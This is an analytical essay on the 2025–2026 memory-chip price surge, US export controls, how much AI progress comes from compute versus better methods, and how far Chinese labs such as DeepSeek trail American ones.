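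In late 2025, AI companies' own demand for ordinary DRAM became the main cause of rising prices. On 29 October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the price forecast for that quarter because cloud companies were ordering more server memory. According to I-Connect007, which carries TrendForce's analysis, these companies were expanding from training models to running them for users. That work needs ordinary servers as well as AI servers, so they also bought large numbers of standard DDR5 modules. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that further orders for these modules from American cloud companies were still the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026.

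TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that the large cloud companies will nearly double their capital spending in 2026 and spend 47% of it on memory and flash storage.

The export controls do not explain the timing of the price rise well. Samsung's rush of HBM sales to China came in December 2024, but the contract price of DDR4 did not move until April 2025. The postponed tariffs are a much more likely trigger. The US government also told Nvidia that April that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, but a Chinese company that lost its H20s could not have replaced them with DDR4.

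The 950PR, Huawei's processor with slower memory, most likely uses something close to LPDDR5X, and a shift in demand towards LPDDR5 also should not raise DDR4 prices far more than LPDDR5 prices. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the contract price of LPDDR5 roughly tripled, to about $10 per GB, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate cited by Wccftech. DDR4 became nearly ten times as expensive over about the same period, though part of the difference reflects its depressed starting price.

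Chinese buyers also paid no visible premium for conventional DRAM. CXMT, which sells almost entirely within China, charged slightly less than its foreign rivals in early 2026, and Chinese resellers led the drop in spot prices that spring. For HBM, by contrast, a broker in Shenzhen was asking thousands of dollars for one stack. Part of that price reflects a worldwide shortage. TrendForce's *HBM3E Spot Prices Said to Be 4–5× LTA Levels* (2026) relays a report that HBM3E costs four to five times as much on the spot market as under long-term agreements.

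### How much HBM takes from ordinary memory

CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* attributes most of the shortage to HBM crowding out the memory that phones, laptops and cars need. New factories will bring little relief before late 2027, and the head of Intel expects none until 2028.

The amount of capacity involved is certainly large. World HBM output in 2025 was very roughly 2.9 billion GB, and a wafer of conventional DRAM yields at least three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM:

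2.9 billion GB × 3 = 8.7 billion GB

The wafers used for HBM could instead have produced about 8.7 billion GB of conventional DRAM, roughly a fifth of the world's annual DRAM output. Losing that much output left the industry with little spare capacity when server orders increased.

But crowding out does not explain why prices accelerated when they did. HBM3E had cost four to five times as much as server DDR5. At the end of 2025, TrendForce expected the gap to narrow to one to two times within a year, and DRAMeXchange reports that some suppliers were moving capacity back from HBM to DDR5. By the second quarter of 2026, HBM was selling at nearly the same price as conventional DRAM, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). If that is a price per GB, a wafer of conventional DRAM brought in about three times as much revenue as a wafer of HBM. Makers probably kept producing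 HBM because they had signed contracts for it and wanted to keep customers such as Nvidia.

CSIS therefore seems right about the industry's lack of spare capacity but gives too little weight to data centres' demand for ordinary memory. It treats conventional DRAM mainly as a consumer product, although it cites estimates that data centres will use 50–70% of all memory chips made in 2026.

HBM may not regain its advantage in revenue per wafer in 2027 either. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit that year, or $24 to $44 per GB, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The DDR5 laptop module cost about $21 per GB in October 2026. Because a wafer yields three times as many gigabytes of DDR5 as of HBM, HBM would have to sell for more than $60 per GB to bring in as much revenue per wafer.

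### More demand or less supply

A price can rise because buyers want more or because sellers offer less, and the quantity sold helps distinguish the two causes. If Chinese companies had moved large amounts of demand to older memory, sales of it should have risen, or manufacturers should at least have tried to sell more, whereas if manufacturers had cut production, sales should have fallen.

For DRAM as a whole, demand was the larger influence. Counterpoint's figures, reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, put revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 369% above a year earlier, with shipments up by only about 4%:

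4.69 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4.5

The average price rose to 4.5 times its earlier level, but factories shipped hardly any more memory. Demand grew strongly while manufacturers could expand only slowly. A fall in supply alone would not explain the price rise, because it would have reduced shipments.

Supply mattered more for the older types. In December 2025, DDR3 buyers planned cautiously, but the price rose anyway because makers had sharply cut output, according to TrendForce's *Specialty DRAM Price Dec. 2025* (2025). DDR4 supply was also shrinking, and many buyers needed the parts for products they already made.

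Smaller Taiwanese companies increased their sales of older memory. In the last quarter of 2025, Nanya's shipments grew by a little over 10% and its average price rose by more than 30%. However, even after rapid growth, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC together had only about 3% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so they could replace only part of the supply that the large makers were withdrawing.

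It is less clear how tight supply will be in the coming months. In October 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who expected the leading makers' supply to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce, however, expects total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Both forecasts could be right if Han's sources buy on the open market. Samsung has reportedly committed 70% of its capacity under long-term agreements that run until 2031, which leaves much less for buyers without such agreements, even if its factories produce more.

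### An upper bound on the effect of Chinese substitution

The effect of Chinese AI companies on world prices depends on how much memory they moved from one type to another. Total DRAM output provides a scale for this. World DRAM revenue was $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq, and the DDR5 laptop module cost $133 for 8 GB at the end of it, or about $16.60 per GB:

$192.6 billion ÷ $16.60 ≈ 11.6 billion GB per quarter

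11.6 billion × 4 ≈ 46 billion GB per year

This is an approximation because manufacturers sell many kinds of memory at different prices. If server memory and HBM raised the average price well above that of a laptop module, actual output would be lower. The last column of the table therefore uses 30 billion GB, which makes China's share larger.

The table counts each GB of HBM as 3 GB to adjust for its higher wafer use, based on an estimate by Wang and colleagues.

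| Memory | Quantity (million GB) | Adjusted for wafer use (million GB) | Share of 46 billion GB | Share of 30 billion GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's stockpile, 13 million stacks of 16 GB | 208 | 624 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Huawei's planned 950PRs in 2026 | 96 | 96 | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Even if HBM took four times as many wafers per GB, the stockpile would be equivalent to only 2.8% of the lower total. The stockpile also cannot explain the price rise, because Samsung had made and sold most of it before the rise began. Any effect should have come mainly in the second half of 2024, but DRAM contract prices started falling that August, according to Asia Business Daily's *November DRAM and NAND Prices Fall Most Sharply This Year*.

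The 950PR's memory is the better measure of substitution, and it is much smaller. Wang and colleagues put CXMT, the most likely supplier, at 9% of world shipments in 2025, which would be about 4.1 billion GB out of 46 billion GB a year. The 96 million GB for the 950PRs would take only a little over 2% of CXMT's shipments.

Small changes in supply or demand can still have large effects on price during a shortage. Wang and colleagues expected DRAM supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026. Suppose that the shortage was 8% and that it caused the whole 4.5-fold increase in the average price. Huawei's 0.3% would be about one twenty-fifth of the shortage. If each equal part of the shortage multiplied the price by the same amount, the effect of Huawei's purchases would be:

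4.5^(1/25) ≈ 1.06

By this crude estimate, Huawei's switch to slower memory raised world prices by about 6%, compared with a total rise of 350%. The real effect was probably smaller, because full-scale shipments of the 950PR were not due until the second half of 2026. The graphics cards Chinese companies have ordered from Nvidia can hardly have added to the rise so far, because commercial deliveries do not begin until 2027.

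The ban on HBM exports to China may have made conventional DRAM slightly cheaper elsewhere. Huawei could have used an estimated 38 million more HBM stacks in 2026 if it could have bought them. Those stacks would have taken as many wafers as 1.8 billion GB of conventional DRAM, or 4–6% of world output. Manufacturers would not have made that many extra stacks during a shortage, and Huawei would mostly have taken HBM from other buyers. But any extra stacks manufacturers did make would have left fewer wafers for conventional DRAM.

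US policy could more plausibly raise prices through the controls on chipmaking equipment. If these controls had cut CXMT's output by a tenth, world DRAM supply would have fallen by about 0.9% and, by the same crude method, prices would have risen by nearly 20%. That loss is hypothetical, and CXMT is adding capacity faster than any of its larger rivals. It would also raise prices by reducing supply, not by shifting Chinese demand towards older memory. SK hynix's DRAM plant in Wuxi could have a similar effect if a lack of equipment reduced its output, but there is no sign that this has happened.

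### Who paid and who gained

Makers of consumer devices had the least protection from higher prices. DRAM can account for up to 30% of the cost of the parts in a phone or laptop, according to CSIS. Dell expected to raise its computer prices by 15–20% as 2026 began. Carmakers also cannot change suppliers quickly, because they take a long time to test and approve a part. Smaller PC makers have turned to unbranded modules with lower-grade chips. TrendForce expects notebook and phone makers to sell fewer devices.

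The largest cloud companies also paid more, but they could afford it and obtained better terms. TrendForce estimates that long-term agreements with price ceilings now cover nearly half of memory purchases. The ceilings slow the rise in average prices, but the agreements leave smaller customers to compete for the remaining supply.

The three large manufacturers gained most. TechInsights expects them to generate about $300 billion in free cash flow in 2026, 65% more than in the whole previous decade. Companies that had kept making older memory also did well. Nanya's operating margin rose from 6% to 39% in one quarter at the end of 2025, and its revenue grew by another 60% in the third quarter of 2026.

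Chinese companies both bought and sold memory as prices rose. In November 2025 the large Chinese cloud companies were using up their memory stocks even faster than their American counterparts, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025). CXMT charged almost as much as foreign makers, so its customers got little relief. Some Chinese resellers who had bought near the peak probably lost money when spot prices fell the following spring.

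The boom also helped Chinese memory makers win customers at home. Liang and Li report that one large Chinese phone maker was buying more from domestic suppliers, and that some equipment companies had moved entirely to Chinese memory chips. An employee of a server manufacturer told them that "availability matters more than price". CXMT's profits and YMTC's sales rose steeply, and both companies expanded, which brought orders to Chinese suppliers of machines and materials. Locally made wafer carriers sold in small numbers in 2025, but some customers expected them to make up more than half of their carrier purchases in 2026. High memory prices have therefore brought money and orders to the supply chain that US equipment controls are meant to hold back.

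Apple wants permission to use Chinese memory as well. CSIS describes a proposal to allow it only in devices sold in China, which would limit the security risk elsewhere. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron oppose opening the market to Chinese makers and argue that government action could distort it. The proposal would add little to total supply in the short run, because customers have reportedly booked CXMT's output until the end of 2027 and Apple would mostly be taking memory from other buyers. It could still give CXMT a reason to build more factories, as could TrendForce's forecasts that conventional DRAM prices will rise more slowly in 2027 but not fall.

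## How much of AI progress comes from computing power

The case for restricting processors and memory rests on the assumption that a country with less computing power will make slower progress in AI. The size of the slowdown depends on the extent to which better methods can make up for a shortage of processors. Researchers have tried to measure this by estimating how much past progress came from computing power and how much from methods. Their estimates of the gain from better methods over roughly the decade to 2023 range from less than 100-fold to 22,000-fold, largely because some methods help large training runs far more than small ones.

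### Effective compute

The usual accounting multiplies two quantities:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency measures how many fewer operations current methods need than older ones to reach the same performance. If a laboratory can match last year's model with a third of the operations, its efficiency has tripled.

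Suppose that in one year compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold. Because the two factors multiply, their shares have to be worked out on a logarithmic scale, where they add up:

Compute: log 4 ÷ log 12 ≈ 56%

Efficiency: log 3 ÷ log 12 ≈ 44%

These made-up numbers are close to published ones. A Google DeepMind paper summarised by i-SCOOP splits recent yearly growth into 1.5× from better hardware, 2.5× from higher spending and at least 3× from algorithms, or about 11× in all. On a logarithmic scale, the shares are 17%, 38% and 45%. Export controls directly affect the first two because they deny a country better hardware and limit how much its money can buy.

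Models improve much more slowly than effective compute grows. Researchers usually track loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093. Four times the compute therefore lowers that part by about 12%, and twelve times the effective compute lowers it by about 21%.

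### Training, experiments and serving users

Most estimates of how much computing power contributes to AI progress count only the operations used to train the model itself. Laboratories also need processors to run experiments and serve users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that more compute lets researchers run more experiments. The estimates reflect that compute only indirectly, when a successful experiment raises algorithmic efficiency, and they count the gain as algorithmic progress.

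Serving users can leave fewer processors for research and training. A laboratory with 100,000 processors might use 50,000 to serve users, 30,000 to run experiments and 20,000 to train its next model. If it lost 30,000 processors and refused to cut its service, research and training would have to share 20,000 instead of 50,000. A 30% loss of hardware would then reduce the computing power available for improving models by 60%. Even Google has to choose between serving customers and developing models. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an interview reported by 龙 in *谷歌CEO最新访谈* that the company's cloud business was giving up short-term revenue so that Google DeepMind could have the processors.

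Laboratories can also trade compute used to train a model against compute used to run it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, note that leading developers train their models on up to 100 times more text than would make the best use of training compute alone, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, use much more compute for each answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to such models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute (the compute for the first and usually longest stage of training).

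A shortage of high-bandwidth memory mainly slows serving users and reinforcement learning, because both consist largely of decode, the generation of output one token at a time. The accounting of AI progress counts operations but not memory bandwidth, so it misses the gains from methods such as FlashAttention, which makes the same calculation faster by moving less data to and from memory. Such gains are among the most useful for a laboratory with slow memory.

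### Ho and colleagues' estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the starting point for most of this research. They collected results for 230 language models, of which 103 were transformers, the design behind today's language models, and most of the others were older recurrent networks such as LSTMs. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of text it was trained on and its date. They attributed any improvement associated with the date, after allowing for size and data, to better methods.

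By this measure, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. Gundlach and colleagues put the study's total gain for 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues still thought that growth in compute had probably contributed more than methods to the most recent gains.

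A model's date is a poor proxy for the methods used to build it, because newer models also tend to be bigger. If the formula gets the effect of size slightly wrong, some of the benefit of compute gets counted as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a critique in which Whitfill argues that correcting for this could cut the estimate of algorithmic progress by about a factor of ten.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

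Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000× gain by experiment. They trained a small transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than 2×. Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer with all the improvements they tested reduced it by 7.9×, less than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains, apparently because the effects of several improvements overlap.

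The total came to about 76×, even with generous allowances from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers (which cut text into tokens). That left a gap of 290× unexplained.

Most of the explanation seems to be scale. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. If the removable loss falls as C^−a with the old method and C^−b with the new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a, the saving from the new method grows in proportion to

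C^(1 − a/b)

If a is 80% of b, for example, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the saving 1,000^0.2 ≈ 4 times as large without any new discovery. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

The researchers then extended these curves to the compute that large models used in 2023:

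| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 scale | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The first two rows depend on scale. Someone training a model with only 10^16 operations would have gained about 20× from all the methods together, less than the 32× that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to ten years of hardware improvement under Moore's law.

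The extrapolation is very long. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights. Training it on the usual 20 tokens of text per weight takes about 10^17 operations, so the curves have to hold up to 100,000 times that many. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would greatly change the 352× figure, and LSTMs have been tuned far less at scale than transformers. The total is also still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure, though part of that gap could come from data.

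Patel and Han tested the effect of data directly. They combined the best public training recipe and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 operations, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12× gain and better training recipes gave 3.7×. The two gains hardly interacted, so they multiply to about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year.

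Filtering training text could help a country short of processors, since it takes skill more than hardware. A training run of 10^19 operations takes a single H100 about seven hours at a typical 40% of its top speed. But Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. They also argue that much of the research on models went into making large training runs possible, by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and that efficiency was never the main benefit. A laboratory that cannot do large runs gets little from the work on stability and memory.

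How much would a laboratory lose if its compute stopped growing? Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works through a similar case with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26:

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

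With only 10^25 operations, the company's 2026 methods would have matched what 2025 methods achieve with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5×. A company whose compute is frozen therefore loses some of the benefit of new methods, but over one year it keeps about three-quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. Davidson expects the difference to be small in practice because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time. A country under export controls for five or ten years should lose more, since its rivals would increasingly choose methods that suit runs it lacks the compute to carry out.

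### What it costs to develop a new method

A method that helps only at large scale may still take little computing power to invent. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to calculate the total number of operations in its experiments and the combined speed of the hardware.

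The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight Nvidia processors. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed could repeat them in just over a day:

4 × 10^19 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 per second) = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

A quarter of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a way of spreading a training run over many processors, was tested on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

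Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on computing power. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

I'd be wrong to treat half as a small loss without knowing which half.

 

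The count weights every innovation equally, although Gundlach and colleagues found that one of them, the transformer, accounts for most of the gain.

Published papers also leave out failed experiments and often the later checks that an idea still holds in a large model. But researchers under a cap would probably have used their compute more carefully, so some of the excluded half might have appeared anyway. Pichai similarly thinks some constraint helps Google's own researchers because it pushes them towards better algorithms, including ones that use less memory.

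The computing power needed to develop an innovation is also rising. Excluding innovations that took very few operations, the number of operations used grew by about 2.5× a year. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 operations, or about a month on the equivalent of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed. A large country could easily supply that. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of roughly 880,000 H100s. If only one idea in 50 worked, finding it would take the equivalent of 50,000 H100s for a month, or about 6% of that output. This would be much harder for a single laboratory that also had to serve users.

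### Evidence from leading laboratories in 2026

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) attributes the model's above-trend score on the company's internal capability index to more compute and organisational investment, without separating the two. The assessment was meant to check whether AI was speeding up the company's AI research, and it found no significant overall acceleration. Crediting compute also supported that reassuring answer.

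A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave more credit to AI's help with research, calling it a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in how quickly they came out (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The two accounts are compatible if the help became important only recently. AI that does research also runs on processors, so its help would be another way for compute to produce better methods.

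In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of a series of models on a fixed sample of the company's own code (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news (*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026).

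*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the series by the research organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio between the two rates depends on how the trend is fitted and could be anywhere from four to ten.

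Standard scaling laws predict that loss should fall more and more slowly, so something other than steady growth in compute must have changed. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute to draw on. If so, the steep line reflects a company catching up rather than a burst of discovery, and its slope is a poor guide to future progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, passes on concerns that a change of tokenizer or the small sample may have distorted the curve.

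OpenAI's models improved greatly while their pretraining loss stayed almost flat. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their loss was about the same, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of this difference to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not measure reinforcement learning. In 2026, by contrast, loss fell sharply, but the main capability indices showed no matching break in trend.

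Reinforcement learning uses a great deal of compute, so its gains cannot be credited to better methods alone. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to rise faster around the time developers adopted reasoning, expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more compute for each answer. These changes came within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. On one test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, progress did not accelerate.

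The timing of recent speedups suggests that the training method mattered. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggests that each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning. A general increase in compute would not obviously have produced two jumps a year apart.

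### Two readings for a country short of processors

Barnett's evidence supports the view that researchers can develop good ideas with little compute. If so, a country short of processors loses only the progress that comes from adding compute. Its researchers can keep improving their methods, and each gain in efficiency reduces the number of processors needed to reach a given level of capability. Export controls would then delay each capability by a limited time.

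The other reading is that discovering better methods depends on compute. Researchers with few processors test fewer ideas, cannot tell which ones will work at scale, and gain less from those they adopt. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method could even look worse than its predecessor in a small experiment but better in a large one. On this reading, a processor shortage slows the growth of both compute and efficiency.

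The earlier example shows how much depends on which reading is right. A leading country's compute grows 4× a year and its efficiency 3×. A second country starts at the same level, but its compute grows only 2× a year. In the last column, efficiency depends so strongly on compute that, on a logarithmic scale, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of efficiency.

| | Leader | Follower, if methods do not depend on compute | Follower, if they do |
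|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, growth per year | 4× | 2× | 2× |
| Efficiency, growth per year | 3× | 3× | 1.7× |
| Effective compute, growth per year | 12× | 6× | 3.5× |
| Effective compute after three years | 1,728× | 216× | 42× |
| Time behind the leader after three years | – | 10 months | 18 months |

The leader's column is the same in both cases. An analyst who saw only that column would assign 56% of the leader's progress to compute and 44% to methods, and could not tell whether the follower would be 10 or 18 months behind. The accounting describes how much each factor grew, but not what would have happened to one if the other had grown more slowly.

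Historical data do little to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, because the two have nearly always improved together. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew by 4.1× a year, so time and compute are almost the same variable. Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. The researchers calculate that the same series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models gains about 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary transformers, over which it has a constant 2× advantage.

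The transformer fits each reading only in part. One modern processor could demonstrate it in about a day, but most of its value appeared only when companies trained much larger models. If other important methods are like this, a country short of processors can invent them, or read about them, without being able to use them fully. It would then fall between the two follower columns, and nearer the better one as long as useful ideas keep spreading between countries. Barnett's 36 innovations were all public, so the list leaves out the closed laboratories' own methods, which may be more expensive to develop and harder to copy.

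Davidson wants AI companies to publish how well their newest methods perform with the previous year's compute. Those results would show how much of the gain remains when compute is held constant, though not whether the company could have found the methods with fewer processors. Answering that question would require observing capable researchers who work for years with much less compute than their rivals. Export controls have created roughly this situation in China, but Chinese researchers can also study and adopt American methods, so their results reflect copying as well as discovery.

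## Chinese AI laboratories with limited computing power

In late 2026 the United States has perhaps seven times as much AI computing power as China, and the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by two to ten months, depending on the test. If effective compute grows elevenfold a year, a sevenfold shortage would put a country about ten months behind, which matches the longest lag. This does not explain why some tests show a much shorter lag, or how small laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot stay so close when their hardware shortage is probably far greater than sevenfold.

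### How much computing power China has

Nobody publishes an official figure for China's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government cannot know how Chinese companies use computing power unless providers have to identify their customers. Combining separate estimates still gives a rough minimum in H100-equivalents.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents |
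|---|---|
| Huawei processors sold by March 2026 | 880,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad in 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| Nvidia H20s | 200,000 |
| Nvidia H200s sold from August to October 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | about 2.2 million |

The Huawei figure uses sales estimates from *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026): 907,000 Ascend 910Cs, each counted as 0.76 of an H100, and 600,000 older 910Bs, each counted as roughly 0.3. ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, gives the figure for rented capacity and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The H20 row assumes 1.3 million chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote before the April 2025 licence requirement that an order of that size would more than double China's stock.

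The true total is higher than the table's 2.2 million H100-equivalents because the table leaves out Nvidia processors from before the October 2023 rules, smuggled chips, chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei, and everything Huawei has sold since March. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026), puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's. If China had only 2.2 million, the United States would have about 15 million. But Nvidia alone will make about 23 million in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, and sells very few of them to China. Either China has well over 2.2 million or the ratio is higher than seven. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing power at about 1.7 million, more than three-quarters of the table's total.

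H100-equivalents do not measure memory, so they understate the H20's capability. The H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic power but nearly 20% more memory bandwidth, so China's 1.3 million H20s are equivalent to 200,000 H100s in arithmetic power and about 1.5 million in memory bandwidth.

China also lacks very large sites. Cottier and Bye estimated the computing power of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images, used the counts to calculate how much heat the buildings can shed and how much power the computers inside can draw, and assumed each building was filled with the processors Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. Only two other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The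 world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's computing power.

A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would occupy all of the Huawei Horinger campus for about six months and Colossus 2 for less than two weeks, if both ran at 40% of top speed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

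### How far behind the models are

Most measures of the lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This roughly compares China with the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but it leaves out Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights. Bloomberg reported Alibaba's claim that the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

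*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag at release as the number of days since a closed model on public sale first reached the same score on one index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December, no newer Chinese model had replaced it, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag is therefore lowest at release and grows until a newer model arrives, so an average over time will always be higher than the lag at release.

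| Measure | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis composite: DeepSeek-V3 nearly matches GPT-4o | December 2024 | 7 |
| Raschka: DeepSeek-R1 at release | January 2025 | 4.3 |
| Epoch AI: earlier average | before 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI: average since January | 2026 | 4 |
| Raschka: Kimi K3 at release | summer 2026 | 3.1 |
| Mozilla: length of task completed | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Raschka: Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | November 2026 | 2.1 |

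The first row compares SemiAnalysis's composite scores for GPT-4o (95.5) and DeepSeek-V3 (94.1), which came out seven months later. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, earlier estimated the average gap at about 7 points, or three months. Its figure for 2026 is 8 points, or four months.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, fits trends to METR's data on how long a task a model can complete in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so open models' lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). For open models, it doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in under a year, but extrapolating such a short series to 2027 is risky.

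The lag has clearly shrunk since 2024, but the measures differ on what has happened since early 2025. Raschka's figures for Chinese releases fall from 130 days to 64, while Epoch AI's average rises by a month. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It also estimates a longer lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. One of its authors says in the discussion below the analysis that they had expected DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, to narrow the gap more than it did. On one threshold discussed there, V4-Pro matched some models from five months earlier and others from eight or nine months earlier.

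### DeepSeek's hardware and training bill

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, bought processors long before most Chinese companies saw a need for them. High-Flyer had 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. It then spent about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had that many chips. DeepSeek therefore began with a stock of chips that the October 2022 export rules did not affect.

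In December 2024, DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gave the training time as 2.788 million processor-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s:

2.788 million ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours ≈ 57 days

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report puts the cost of training the model at $5.6 million, assuming that each GPU rents for $2 an hour. The report states that this excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the cost of owning a cluster and paying staff. The later paper on R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, adds $294,000 for the further training. Neither figure shows what it would cost a new company to do the same, since that company would also have to pay for its failed experiments.

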